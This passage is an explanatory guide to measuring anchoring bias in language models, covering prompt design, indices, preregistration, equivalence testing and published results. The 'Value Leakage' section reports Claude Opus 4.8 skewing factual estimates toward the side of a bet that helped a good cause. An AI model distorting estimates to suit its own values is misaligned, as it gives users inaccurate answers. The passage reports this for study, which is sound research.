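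Comparative questions are harder to control for because removing the number leaves nothing to compare with. In the test by Malberg and colleagues, the anchored prompt included a question about whether the manager intended to allocate more than a given percentage, and the control prompt left it out. The difference between the answers therefore includes any effect of being asked to compare and of the words "more than", as well as any effect of the number. A closer control would be a comparison without a number, such as whether the library lent more or fewer books than the one in the next town.

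Similar problems arise when models act as graders. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) includes a separate control that presents the task as a revision without showing an earlier score.

### One question in five versions

The core of a test needs five prompts per question. They follow Jhang's design, with one change explained below.

Baseline:

> The only public library in a small English market town counts the books it lends. How many books did it lend on an average open day last year? Give your best estimate even if you are unsure. End with a line that contains only your estimate, as a whole number in digits.

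High irrelevant anchor:

> The only public library in a small English market town counts the books it lends. A random-number generator with no connection to the library produced the number 240. Did the library lend more or fewer than 240 books on an average open day last year? How many books did it lend on an average open day last year? Give your best estimate even if you are unsure. End with a line that contains only your estimate, as a whole number in digits.

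Low irrelevant anchor:

> The only public library in a small English market town counts the books it lends. A random-number generator with no connection to the library produced the number 160. Did the library lend more or fewer than 160 books on an average open day last year? How many books did it lend on an average open day last year? Give your best estimate even if you are unsure. End with a line that contains only your estimate, as a whole number in digits.

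High informative anchor:

> The only public library in a small English market town counts the books it lends. The local newspaper reported that its average for last year was 240. Did the library lend more or fewer than 240 books on an average open day last year? How many books did it lend on an average open day last year? Give your best estimate even if you are unsure. End with a line that contains only your estimate, as a whole number in digits.

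Low informative anchor:

> The only public library in a small English market town counts the books it lends. The local newspaper reported that the library lent an average of 160 books per open day last year. Did the library lend more or fewer than 160 books on an average open day last year? How many books did it lend on an average open day last year? Give your best estimate even if you are unsure. End with a line that contains only your estimate, as a whole number in digits.

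The baseline contains no digits, so the anchor is the only number in any version. All four anchored prompts include the comparative question. Jhang describes a comparative question only for the random numbers, so the two kinds of prompt in that study differed in how they presented the number as well as in where it came from. Since a comparison tends to strengthen anchoring, this probably made source selectivity look lower than it was.

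With the standard deviations from the earlier library example (40 for the model and 80 for the newspaper), a rational estimator would give the same answer after either random number, but its answers after the two newspaper reports would differ by 16 books. That difference is small compared with a spread of 40 between individual answers, so each version of the prompt needs many repeats.

### Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications

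All these choices are defensible, and together they can decide the result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated this by running an anchoring test in every combination of six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) | A human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
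| Anchor distance | High, medium or low |
| Delivery | Comparative, embedded or incidental |
| Question | Five estimation questions |
| Outliers | Included or excluded |

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, each with its own anchoring index. Some indices were negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor. Others were near 0, and some were above 1, compared with the 0.3 to 0.6 that Vaccaro gives as typical for people. Depending on the specification chosen, a researcher could report that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that their estimates move away from the anchor.

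Testing several models doesn't remove the problem. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could truthfully report consistent, human-like anchoring in three models from different families without mentioning the rest. There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, so finding three that agree isn't strong evidence.

The range overstates how much the design choices matter. Each index comes from a single question, whereas most studies average over many, and random variation alone will produce some extreme values among so many results. If every specification had a true index of 0.2 and each measurement had an independent random error of about 0.3, the lowest of 2,430 results would be around −0.85 and the highest around 1.25. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. But the warning holds even if much of the spread is noise, because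 a researcher who tries many versions and reports one can pick a chance result as easily as a real effect.

The index from a study with a single design therefore applies only to that model, that delivery and that anchor distance. An index of 0.4 in one paper and 0.1 in another doesn't show that the first model is more biased, unless the prompts were the same. The number of prompt versions the researchers tried before the published one also matters, but few papers report it.

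### What to fix in advance

Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a time-stamped plan before collecting any data. For an anchoring test, the plan should contain at least the following.

The plan should start with the exact model version, because a name like "GPT-4" covers several models, and a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. It should give the full identifier, the access dates and the settings, including temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For a model with downloadable weights, it should identify the exact file and any compression of the weights.

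The prompts should appear word for word, including any system prompt, since small changes in wording can change the answers. Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose how many versions of the prompt they piloted, on which models, and whether the pilot results shaped their hypotheses.

Parsing, the step that extracts the estimate from the model's reply, can make a model seem anchored when it isn't. Suppose a model replies, "240 seems high for a small town. I would say 205." A program that takes the first number records 240, so a model that rejects both anchors in this way gets an index of 1. The example prompts therefore ask for the estimate alone on the last line. Malberg and colleagues instead let the model reason freely, then used a second prompt to extract the option it had chosen.

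The plan also needs a rule for retries. If a model often declines to answer after a random number but rarely after a newspaper report, retrying until it gives a number affects the two conditions differently. Jhang allowed one retry when a reply was unusable, kept the first valid answer, and made every request in a separate conversation.

Exclusions can change the result even more. Suppose that of ten answers after the high anchor, nine are 210 and one is 2,400, while the answers after the low anchor average 200. The outlier raises the high-anchor average from 210 to 429 and the index from about 0.13 to about 2.9. Either keeping or excluding it may be reasonable, but a researcher who chooses after seeing both results can't claim to have predicted the one they report.

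Publishing a study's plan makes it easier for readers to see what changed and judge whether it matters. Jhang published the plan in October 2026, before the main data collection, and later recorded the departures from it. One was a decision to keep 359 completed answers from a session with a file-permission error.

The economist John Horton and colleagues have questioned whether preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can run it again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to keep trying versions until one works. Sharing the code doesn't solve this, because others can repeat the published version but can't see the ones the researchers abandoned. A dishonest researcher could still run the whole search first and preregister the version that worked, but would then have to lie in the required account of pilot work.

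A harder objection is that any single registered design is arbitrary, however carefully the researchers chose it. Vaccaro proposes registering a set of designs along with the rule for combining their results. For the library test, researchers could register three ways of delivering the anchor and two anchor distances for each of 30 questions, and commit to reporting all six indices, including any that show no effect.

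## Measuring the shift

After collecting answers with a high anchor, a low anchor and no anchor, a tester has to choose a scale for the shift, then separate the shift from random variation in the model's answers. A poor choice at either step can make a model look anchored when it isn't, or hide a real effect.

### Choosing a scale

| Measure | Formula | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Linear index | (high answer − low answer) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor) | Quantities within a narrow range, such as ages or exam marks |
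| Logarithmic index | The same, with the logarithm of each number | Prices, populations and other quantities that span orders of magnitude |
| Log-odds index | The same, with ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for each probability p | Probabilities |
| One-anchor index | (answer − baseline) ÷ (anchor − baseline) | Finding out which of the two anchors had the effect |
| Relative error | Size of (anchored answer − baseline answer) ÷ baseline answer, averaged | Prompts with a single anchor, or an anchor in different units from the answer |

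The linear and logarithmic indices are often close. With anchors of 300 and 133 and answers of 220 and 190, the linear index is (220 − 190) ÷ (300 − 133) and the logarithmic index is ln(220/190) ÷ ln(300/133). Both are about 0.18.

The linear and logarithmic indices differ when the anchors are far apart. For example, if anchors of 1,000 and 1,000,000 for a city's population produce answers of 20,000 and 60,000, the linear index is only 0.04, although the answer tripled. The logarithmic index is 0.16, because it compares ratios. It needs positive numbers and a true zero, so it doesn't work for temperatures in Celsius.

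The logarithmic scale also makes averaging over questions easier. The ratio between Jhang's high and low anchors is always about 2.25, so a given percentage shift in the answer counts equally on every question.

For probabilities, the choice between a linear and a log-odds index matters most near 0% and 100%. With anchors of 90% and 10% and answers of 40% and 30%, the linear index is 0.125 and the log-odds index is about 0.10. If the answers are 3% and 1%, the linear index drops to 0.025, while the log-odds index rises to about 0.25. The log-odds index reflects the threefold difference between 3% and 1%, which is large for someone insuring against a rare event.

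The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so the tester has to replace these answers with less extreme values. In a separate experiment on probabilities, Jhang raised answers below 0.5% to 0.5% and lowered answers above 99.5% to 99.5%. The choice of cut-off can matter a lot. With the same anchors and answers of 2% and 0%, the index is 0.32 if the 0% is replaced with 0.5%, and 0.69 if it is replaced with 0.1%. The tester should therefore set the cut-off in the plan, before seeing any answers.

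### When chance looks like anchoring

Relative error is useful when the anchor and the answer are hard to put on one scale. In one SynAnchors prompt, a slot machine stops on 114, and the question that follows is about a pelican's weight in kilograms. For such prompts, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* pairs the answers given with and without the anchor, divides each absolute difference by the unanchored answer, and averages the results.

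This average is above zero for any model whose answers vary, even one that ignores the anchor. If such a model answers 90, 100 or 110 with equal chance, two independent answers differ by 9% on average. A tester who compared many pairs of answers, one with the anchor and one without, would report a relative error of 0.09. For comparison, GPT-4o's published score on SynAnchors was 0.114.

To check that a shift exceeds the baseline's own variation, the tester collects two sets of unanchored answers, calculates the relative error between them, and checks whether the relative error for the anchored answers is clearly larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test. Kaplan was measuring whether fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and had every version of each model answer every question twice. On one set of questions,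 the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

Keeping the sign of each difference also removes most of the problem, because chance shifts in opposite directions mostly cancel. In the example, the signed average is still +0.7%, because a rise from 90 to 110 is a larger percentage change than a fall from 110 to 90. Using differences in logarithms instead makes the two changes cancel exactly.

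Taking the absolute value of the anchoring index has the same fault. SynAnchors does this because some models had negative indices on a few questions, where they moved away from the anchor. But chance also produces negative indices, and the absolute value turns them into apparent anchoring. Suppose the model ignores the anchors of 160 and 240 in the library test, and its individual answers have a standard deviation of 40. If the tester averages ten answers per anchor, the signed index is 0 on average, but its absolute value averages about 0.18. With 100 answers per anchor, it still averages about 0.06.

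An unsigned measure also can't show which way the answers moved. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked models to find the errors in short texts and gave them an error count that was sometimes two too high and sometimes two too low. The models had reason to believe this number, so it was not an irrelevant anchor. Yang's sensitivity index is the absolute change in the reported count from a prompt that gave no number, divided by the true count. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.170 after the high number, but its average count fell, from 2.15 below the true count to 2.40 below. The signed difference between its counts after the high and low numbers was 0.21 errors out of a possible 4, an anchoring index of about 0.05.

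GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem. Without a number in the prompt, it reported 7.3 errors too many, so the anchor meant to be high was below its baseline and pulled its estimate down. The one-anchor index handles this case correctly, giving a value of 1 because the model reported exactly the number it was given. But the index becomes unstable when the anchor is close to the baseline, because the divisor is then close to zero.

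### Outliers

Taking medians is the simplest way to limit the effect of extreme answers. In the earlier example, a single answer of 2,400 raised the linear index to about 2.9, and using medians brings it back to about 0.13. Averaging logarithms helps less. If the low-anchor answers are all 200, the logarithmic index is still 0.72.

A median can hide anchoring. Suppose a model answers 200 on 60% of tries and copies the anchor on the other 40%. With anchors of 160 and 240, the averages are 184 and 216, so the index based on averages is 0.4. Both medians are 200, so the index based on medians is 0, even though someone who asks this model a question has a 40% chance of getting an irrelevant number. Both indexes are worth reporting, with one named in the plan as the main result.

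SynAnchors trims the data by discarding the highest 15% and lowest 15% of answers. This doesn't change the median, but it affects significance tests because the remaining answers vary less than the model's full set of answers. If the answers follow a bell curve and there is no real effect, an ordinary t-test that treats the remaining 70% as the full sample will give a false positive about one time in five instead of one in twenty. Yuen's version of the t-test corrects for this. SynAnchors has some protection against these false positives because it counts a question as anchored only if the p-value is below 0.05 and the shift is also large, with an index above 0.4 or a relative error above 0.2.

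Truncation keeps extreme results but caps them. SynAnchors caps each question's index or relative error at 1.0 so a few very large values don't dominate the average. With signed indices, the cap has to apply at both ends. Indices of 1.5 and −1.5 average 0, but capping only the first at 1.0 gives an average of −0.25.

### How many answers and how many questions

Part of the uncertainty in an average index comes from the model, which gives different answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set would have given a somewhat different result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. For n questions with K answers to each prompt, the formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, becomes

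variance of the average index = (variance between questions + variance between repeats ÷ K) ÷ n

More repeats reduce only the second term. In the library example, an index based on one answer per anchor has a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the true index varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 30 questions has these standard errors:

| Answers per anchor | Standard error of the average index |
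|---|---|
| 1 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 0.041 |
| 200 | 0.038 |

Increasing the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 helps a great deal, but increasing it from 50 to 200 barely helps. Beyond that point, the tester needs more questions to improve the measurement.

Resampling by question is safer than treating every answer as a separate piece of evidence, which is a common mistake. The tester calculates an index for each of the 30 questions, draws 30 questions at random with replacement, and averages their indexes. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the 95% interval. All the answers to a question stay together, and so do reworded versions of the same question. With 50 answers per anchor for each question, treating the answers as separate evidence would give a standard error of 0.019, less than half the correct figure.

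*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports 185,271 usable responses on 20 tasks. It resamples the tasks because the number of tasks limits how far the result generalises.

Each question should be asked with both anchors, so that differences between questions don't affect the index. Pairing the questions this way and averaging over repeated answers can also make smaller differences detectable. According to Wang's figures for a coding benchmark with 164 problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem to detect the difference. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

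Miller advises against lowering the temperature as an easier way to reduce noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at that low temperature. For example, the model that copies the anchor 40% of the time would probably answer 200 every time at temperature 0, so the test would miss anchoring that still occurs in normal use.

### Showing that a model does not anchor

If a test finds no significant effect, the model may be invariant, or the test may have been too small to detect a shift. To claim invariance, the tester has to rule out every shift large enough to matter, which is the purpose of an *equivalence test*.

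The tester first chooses the smallest index that would matter. Jhang set it at 0.10 before collecting data. The tester then follows the standard procedure, described in Lakens (2017), *Equivalence Tests*, and runs two one-sided tests, one against a true index of 0.10 or more and the other against a true index of −0.10 or less. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that any remaining effect is too small to matter. This happens exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

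In Jhang's results for random numbers, the average indices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning and gpt-oss-120B were almost identical, between 0.02 and 0.04, but their 95% intervals differed. Claude's ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the narrower 90% interval would just fit inside the equivalence bounds. Gemini's ran from 0.01 to 0.07, which suggests a real effect that is too small to matter. The interval for gpt-oss-120B was so wide that it is compatible with almost any effect. Jhang did not run equivalence tests and states that failing to find an effect does not establish equivalence.

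There is no universal rule for the bound. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision. For anchoring, the answer depends on the numbers that will appear in the model's prompts. An index of 0.10 is a shift of 8 books when the anchors are 80 books apart, but a shift of $10,000 when two list prices are $100,000 apart.

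Drug regulators' standard for equivalence is a useful model for judging the logarithmic index. As Tomek and colleagues explain, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 and 1.25. With Jhang's anchors, that standard would allow an index of about 0.28. A limit of 0.10 is stricter, because at that index the two answers differ by only about 8%.

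When researchers have no better basis for the bound, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is risky for a claim of invariance because a tester who asks fewer questions gets a wider bound.

Showing invariance takes a fairly large test. For a model whose true average index is 0 to have an 80% chance of passing, the bound has to be about 2.9 times the standard error. With a bound of 0.10 and the variances from the library example, the tester needs roughly 43 questions with 50 answers per anchor, or 77 questions with 10 answers per anchor. The second design takes about 1,500 calls to the model instead of 4,300, but the tester has to write 34 more questions.

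Comparing two sets of samples from the same unmodified model is a good check on the equivalence test. If they don't pass, the test is too small to show equivalence for any comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) tests whether more efficient ways of running a model make its output worse. Two comparisons between samples from the unmodified model passed its equivalence test. Two modified versions also passed, and three did not.

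Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average index. If half the questions have a true index of 0.3 and the other half −0.3, the average is 0 and the model passes, although irrelevant numbers are changing its answers to every question. Averaging the absolute values would reveal these shifts, but noise would also raise that average. A better check is to split the answers to each question randomly into two halves, calculate a signed index from each half, and multiply the two. Noise in one half is independent of noise in the other, so the products average 0 if the numbers have no effect. In this example they would average 0.09, because 0.3 × 0.3 and −0.3 × −0.3 both equal 0.09.

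### Using the model's output probabilities

Before a model picks each *token* (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every option. A tester with access to these probabilities can calculate the average answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated draws. This removes the noise from random sampling but not the noise from the choice of questions.

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured the shift in six small models with downloadable weights, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The questions asked what percentage of United Nations members belonged to various groups, such as Asian or French-speaking countries. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the model's probability for each of the 101 answers from "0%" to "100%", rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and used them as weights to average the answers. The shift is the difference between this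 average after a high anchor and after a low one.

The method can detect shifts that leave the model's most likely answer unchanged. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the answers 20%, 30% and 40% after the low anchor, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after the high one. Its most likely answer is 20% both times, but the average rises from 27% to 29%. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, an index of 0.13.

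Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much of the change came from the number itself. The prompt has four parts: the scene with the roulette wheel, the comparative question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. Including or leaving out each part gives 16 combinations, eight of which lack the anchor. The anchor's *Banzhaf value* for a given answer is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each of those eight. The measure comes from the study of voting power. Valencia-Clavijo then averaged this value over the 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one.

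That last average is hard to interpret as anchoring. If the number 65 made every percentage more likely by the same factor, the anchor's Banzhaf value would rise but the estimate wouldn't move. This may partly explain why GPT-Neo-125M often had a positive shift together with a negative change in attribution. Computing Banzhaf values from the average answer instead, over the same 16 combinations, would show how much each part of the prompt contributed to the shift in the estimate. Some combinations are also unnatural prompts, such as a bare number with no question.

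The significance tests have another weakness, which Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges. They treat the 101 answers as separate observations, but all of them come from the same pair of prompts. A low p-value is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to other questions.

Multiple-choice questions make the probabilities easier to obtain, because the answer is a single letter. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four models questions with nine numerical options and put a slot-machine number before each question. Their control replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average answer moved down by 14% of the range of options after the low anchor and up by 20% after the high one. The options span the distance between the anchors, so these shifts add up to an index of roughly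 0.34. The researchers also measured the total change in the probabilities, which can reveal an effect even when the average stays the same, but doesn't show its direction.

Many commercial models don't expose these probabilities. The method is also unsuitable for models that reason before answering, because the probabilities of the final answer depend on the reasoning, which varies between tries. In either case, the tester has to return to repeated draws.

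### A pass/fail rule

A tester who wants to certify that a model ignores irrelevant anchors could adopt the following rule, and publish the bounds and the number of questions before starting:

1. Calculate a signed index for each question, on the scale that suits the quantity, from answers at the temperature the model will run at in use.
2. Average over the questions and find the 90% interval by resampling questions.
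3. Pass the model if the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10, and if the split-half check gives an average product clearly below 0.09 (the upper end of its own 90% interval should be below that figure).
4. Fail the model if the whole interval for the index lies above 0.10 or below −0.10, or if the whole interval for the product lies above 0.09.
5. Call anything else undecided, and repeat the test with a larger set of new questions.

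The last step uses new questions because a tester who keeps adding a few questions and rechecking until the interval happens to fit will eventually pass some models that anchor.

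## Results on factual estimates

When asked for facts and forecasts, language models show anything from no anchoring to near-perfect copying of the anchor. Most of the detailed figures come from models released between 2022 and 2025 that newer models have since replaced. These figures are now historical, but they show which questions and which numbers produce large shifts.

### Models from 2022 to 2025

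SynAnchors has the widest set of scores. One of its 60 comparative questions is how much water the world's avocado growers use in a year. The true figure is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. A few questions have no factual answer, such as how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket. One of the 40 incidental questions gives the number of socks in a drawer, then asks for the number of trees in the Amazon rainforest.

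*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (revised March 2026) reports results for 11 models. Each model answered each version of a question 100 times, except Qwen3-235B, which answered 30 times because of the cost. A question counted as anchored if the shift in the model's answers was large and statistically significant.

| Model | Average index, comparative | Anchored, comparative | Anchored, incidental | Anchored, all questions |
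|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
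| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

In the four largest models, incidental numbers anchored less than half as many questions as comparative ones did. The two smallest models show the opposite pattern, but that may not be anchoring. An incidental question could count as anchored even if the answers moved away from the number, and an odd sentence about socks may confuse a very small model. The comparative score for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is also very unreliable. SynAnchors drops a question when too few usable answers remain, and this model's percentages are consistent only with two of the 60 comparative questions remaining.

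The researchers put the typical human index at 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most models anchor as much as people or more. The models' averages don't really support this, since five of the 11 are below that range and only two are above it. The index is also unsigned, which inflates it.

A high index on the comparative questions isn't necessarily an error either. The anchors have no stated origin and lie between half and twice the true value, so they are useful hints.

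*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on clearly informative numbers. The 62 questions came from Play the Future, a game in which people predict things like next Tuesday's Tesla share price. Every prompt included a first hint, usually a useful fact such as last Tuesday's price. The anchored prompts added a second number, either low or high. Each model answered each prompt 30 times.

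For 42 of the questions, the second number was another fact, such as the lowest or highest price last Tuesday. For 12, it was a prediction attributed to a named player. The players' predictions had a much larger effect. GPT-4's median index, calculated from the differences that Lou and Sun report, was about 0.2 for the facts and about 0.9 for the predictions. On one question, the prompt gave only the previous Sunday's temperature in Ottawa, 68°F, and GPT-4 forecast 68°F all 30 times. When the prompt added a player's forecast of 60°F or 76°F, GPT-4's answers moved most of the way to that forecast.

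Some movement was justified, because a forecast is evidence. If the player's forecast was about as reliable as last week's temperature, the correct index was 0.5. An index of 0.9 would be correct only if the forecast's typical error was a third of the error from using last week's temperature. The prompt gave no reason to think the player was that accurate, so GPT-4 probably gave the players' forecasts too much weight. Across the dataset, GPT-4's average index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study.

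Lou and Sun also report that anchoring was not significant "when given irrelevant hints", but this result is weak evidence about irrelevant anchors. In those eight questions, only the first hint was irrelevant. One question asked how many upvotes a post on Reddit would get, and the first hint was the forum's number of subscribers. The low and high anchors were the fewest and most upvotes among the forum's last ten posts, which are good evidence for the answer. The models' answers also varied so much that 30 runs couldn't reliably show a shift. GPT-4's answers moved almost the full distance between the anchors on three of the eight questions and in the wrong direction on four.

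Malberg and colleagues tested anchoring in 20 models from 2024 and earlier by having them act as managers allocating a budget. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scores ranged from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku, with an average of 0.39. Anchoring had the fifth-highest average of the 30 biases in the study. These scores aren't anchoring indices, so their resemblance to the figures above is a coincidence.

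On the budget question, GPT-4o was more anchored than GPT-4o-mini (0.60 versus 0.40), whereas on SynAnchors the larger model was less anchored. A likely reason is that a larger model knows more facts, which helps with questions about avocado farming but not with a budget that has no correct answer. The question "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" could also pass for a colleague's suggestion, which a more capable model may be better at picking up.

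### Frontier models in 2026

There is less evidence on current models. In the two-source experiment by Jhang, random numbers barely changed the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, but those models could already answer most of the questions correctly. AnchorBench found that even leading commercial models shifted their estimates toward plausible anchors. Neither result shows how anchors affect a frontier model's estimates when it has to guess.

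*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's values affect its answers to questions that are almost impossible to answer from memory, such as how many black spots there are on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet between the user and a friend, in which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a stated threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version swapped the causes. With the threshold at the median of the model's unanchored answers, about 90% of Claude Opus 4.8's estimates fell on the side that helped the good cause.

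The threshold is also an anchor. Betley and colleagues repeated the test with thresholds at the 20th and 80th percentiles of the unanchored answers, close to the 15th and 85th that Jacowitz and Kahneman used. Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave much higher estimates with the high threshold than with the low one, even when the good cause was on the same side. The researchers call this strong anchoring but give no effect size.

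The model's preference for the good cause could produce the same pattern without any anchoring. Suppose a model would normally answer 100, the thresholds are 60 and 160, and an estimate below the threshold helps the good cause. The model can still answer 100 when the threshold is 160, but must answer lower, say 55, when it is 60. The difference of 45 gives an apparent anchoring index of 0.45, even though the model lowered its answer only to help the good cause. Swapping the causes doesn't fix this, because an estimate above the threshold then helps the good cause, so the model raises its answer for the high threshold and keeps it at 100 for the low one. To isolate anchoring, a tester would need to state the same thresholds without attaching consequences to them.

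Even then, the threshold would not be clearly irrelevant. People who bet on a quantity usually pick a threshold that it could fall above or below, so a reader could reasonably treat the threshold as a rough guess at the quantity.

When Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning began with an estimate on the good side of the threshold, its final answer was on the good side 92% of the time, compared with 48% when it began with an estimate on the bad side. Betley and colleagues think this is probably anchoring on the first estimate. It could also be that the model keeps the same assumptions throughout, such as the number of spots per giraffe, and these affect both estimates. Replacing the first estimate with a different number partway through the reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations.

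Betley and colleagues also note that recent models often ignore the hints that earlier researchers planted in prompts to test whether models disclose what influenced them. This fits the low scores for random numbers in Jhang's test. A model that ignores obvious hints can still be easily influenced when it has little other information.

### Confidence and accuracy

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) looked for a way to predict which answers an irrelevant number will shift. They took 50 questions from a public collection of human anchoring experiments and put a sentence about a slot machine before each. For each question, they gave the model nine possible answers and calculated the probability it assigned to each.

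Their measure of confidence is the highest probability that any of the nine answers receives without the anchor. If the model gives 0.8 to "78" when asked how old Gandhi was when he died, its confidence is 0.8, whether or not 78 is right. They measured accuracy separately, as the distance between the model's average answer and the truth. The shift is the *total variation distance* between the probabilities with and without the anchor:

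shift = ½ × sum over the nine answers of |probability with anchor − probability without anchor|

If an anchor changes the probabilities of three answers from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the shift is 0.1, because a tenth of the total probability has moved from the first answer to the third.

Across six models, answers with higher confidence shifted less toward the anchor. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with a shift about 0.04 smaller. After controlling for confidence, accuracy made no detectable difference, and confident wrong answers shifted about as little as confident right ones. The main results held when the researchers expanded the set to 99 questions.

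This is roughly what we should expect, because a model can't check its answer against the truth, so only its own certainty can limit the anchor's effect. Part of the relationship is also arithmetic, since an anchor of the same strength changes a confident model's probabilities less. Suppose an anchor triples the odds of some answer. If that answer had a probability of 0.40, it rises to 0.67, a change of 27 percentage points. If it had a probability of 0.05 because the model was nearly sure of something else, it rises to 0.14, a change of 9 points.

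The finding is still useful, because a tester can measure confidence without knowing the correct answer. An operator could flag low-confidence estimates as the ones most likely to depend on stray numbers. The finding also means that a model could pass an invariance test just by being overconfident.

### Post-training and the pull of high anchors

The six models were three versions each of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B. The base version only predicts text. The instruction-tuned version had *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The distilled version was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

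| Model | Change in shift per standard deviation of confidence | Moved toward low anchor | Moved toward high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | −0.055 | 92% | 92% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −0.053 | 64% | 78% |
| Llama, distilled | −0.066 | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen, base | −0.023 | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −0.084 | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen, distilled | −0.017 | 74% | 90% |

Owusu and Feldman conclude that post-training strengthens the link between confidence and resistance. When they pooled the models by type, the link was weak and not significant for the base models but clear for the others. The individual results in the table support this conclusion less consistently. The link is almost identical in the base and instruction-tuned Llama models, and it is weakest of all in the distilled Qwen model. That model was built from a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, so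 it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

Owusu and Feldman suggest that the link looks weak in the pooled base models partly because the models' confidence scales differ. A confidence of 0.5 may be high for one base model and low for the other. If so, the weak pooled result wouldn't show that base models lack the link, and post-training may mainly make confidence easier to compare between models, which would help an operator who wants one cut-off for all of them.

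High anchors shifted the probabilities more than low ones in all six models, and the difference was significant in four. The last two columns of the table show that some of these shifts were not anchoring. After a low anchor, the instruction-tuned Qwen model's average answer moved toward the anchor on exactly half of the questions, as expected by chance. The slot-machine sentence changed the model's answers without consistently lowering them. The prompt without an anchor left out the whole sentence, so the study can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the words around it.

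Owusu and colleagues used a better control, the string of Xs, in their later multiple-choice study. The high anchor still moved the average answer further than the low anchor in the Qwen models and the base Llama model. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the high anchor moved the average answer by 2% of the range of options, compared with 6% for the low anchor. High anchors may therefore tend to have a larger effect, but not in every model.

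The choice of anchors could also explain some of the difference. In the Gandhi question, the low anchor is 64 and the high anchor is 79. Gandhi died at 78, so a model whose estimates are near the right answer is already much closer to the high anchor. Setting the anchors at matching percentiles of each model's baseline would make the comparison fairer.

### Where the number acts inside the model

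A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. *Activation patching* means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another with an altered prompt, to see how much that part affects the answer.

The SynAnchors researchers did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the model on an anchored prompt and recorded its internal states. They then disrupted the answer by running the model again with random noise added to key words, including the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower". Finally, they restored the original state of one word at one layer at a time and measured how far the answer's probabilities returned to normal.

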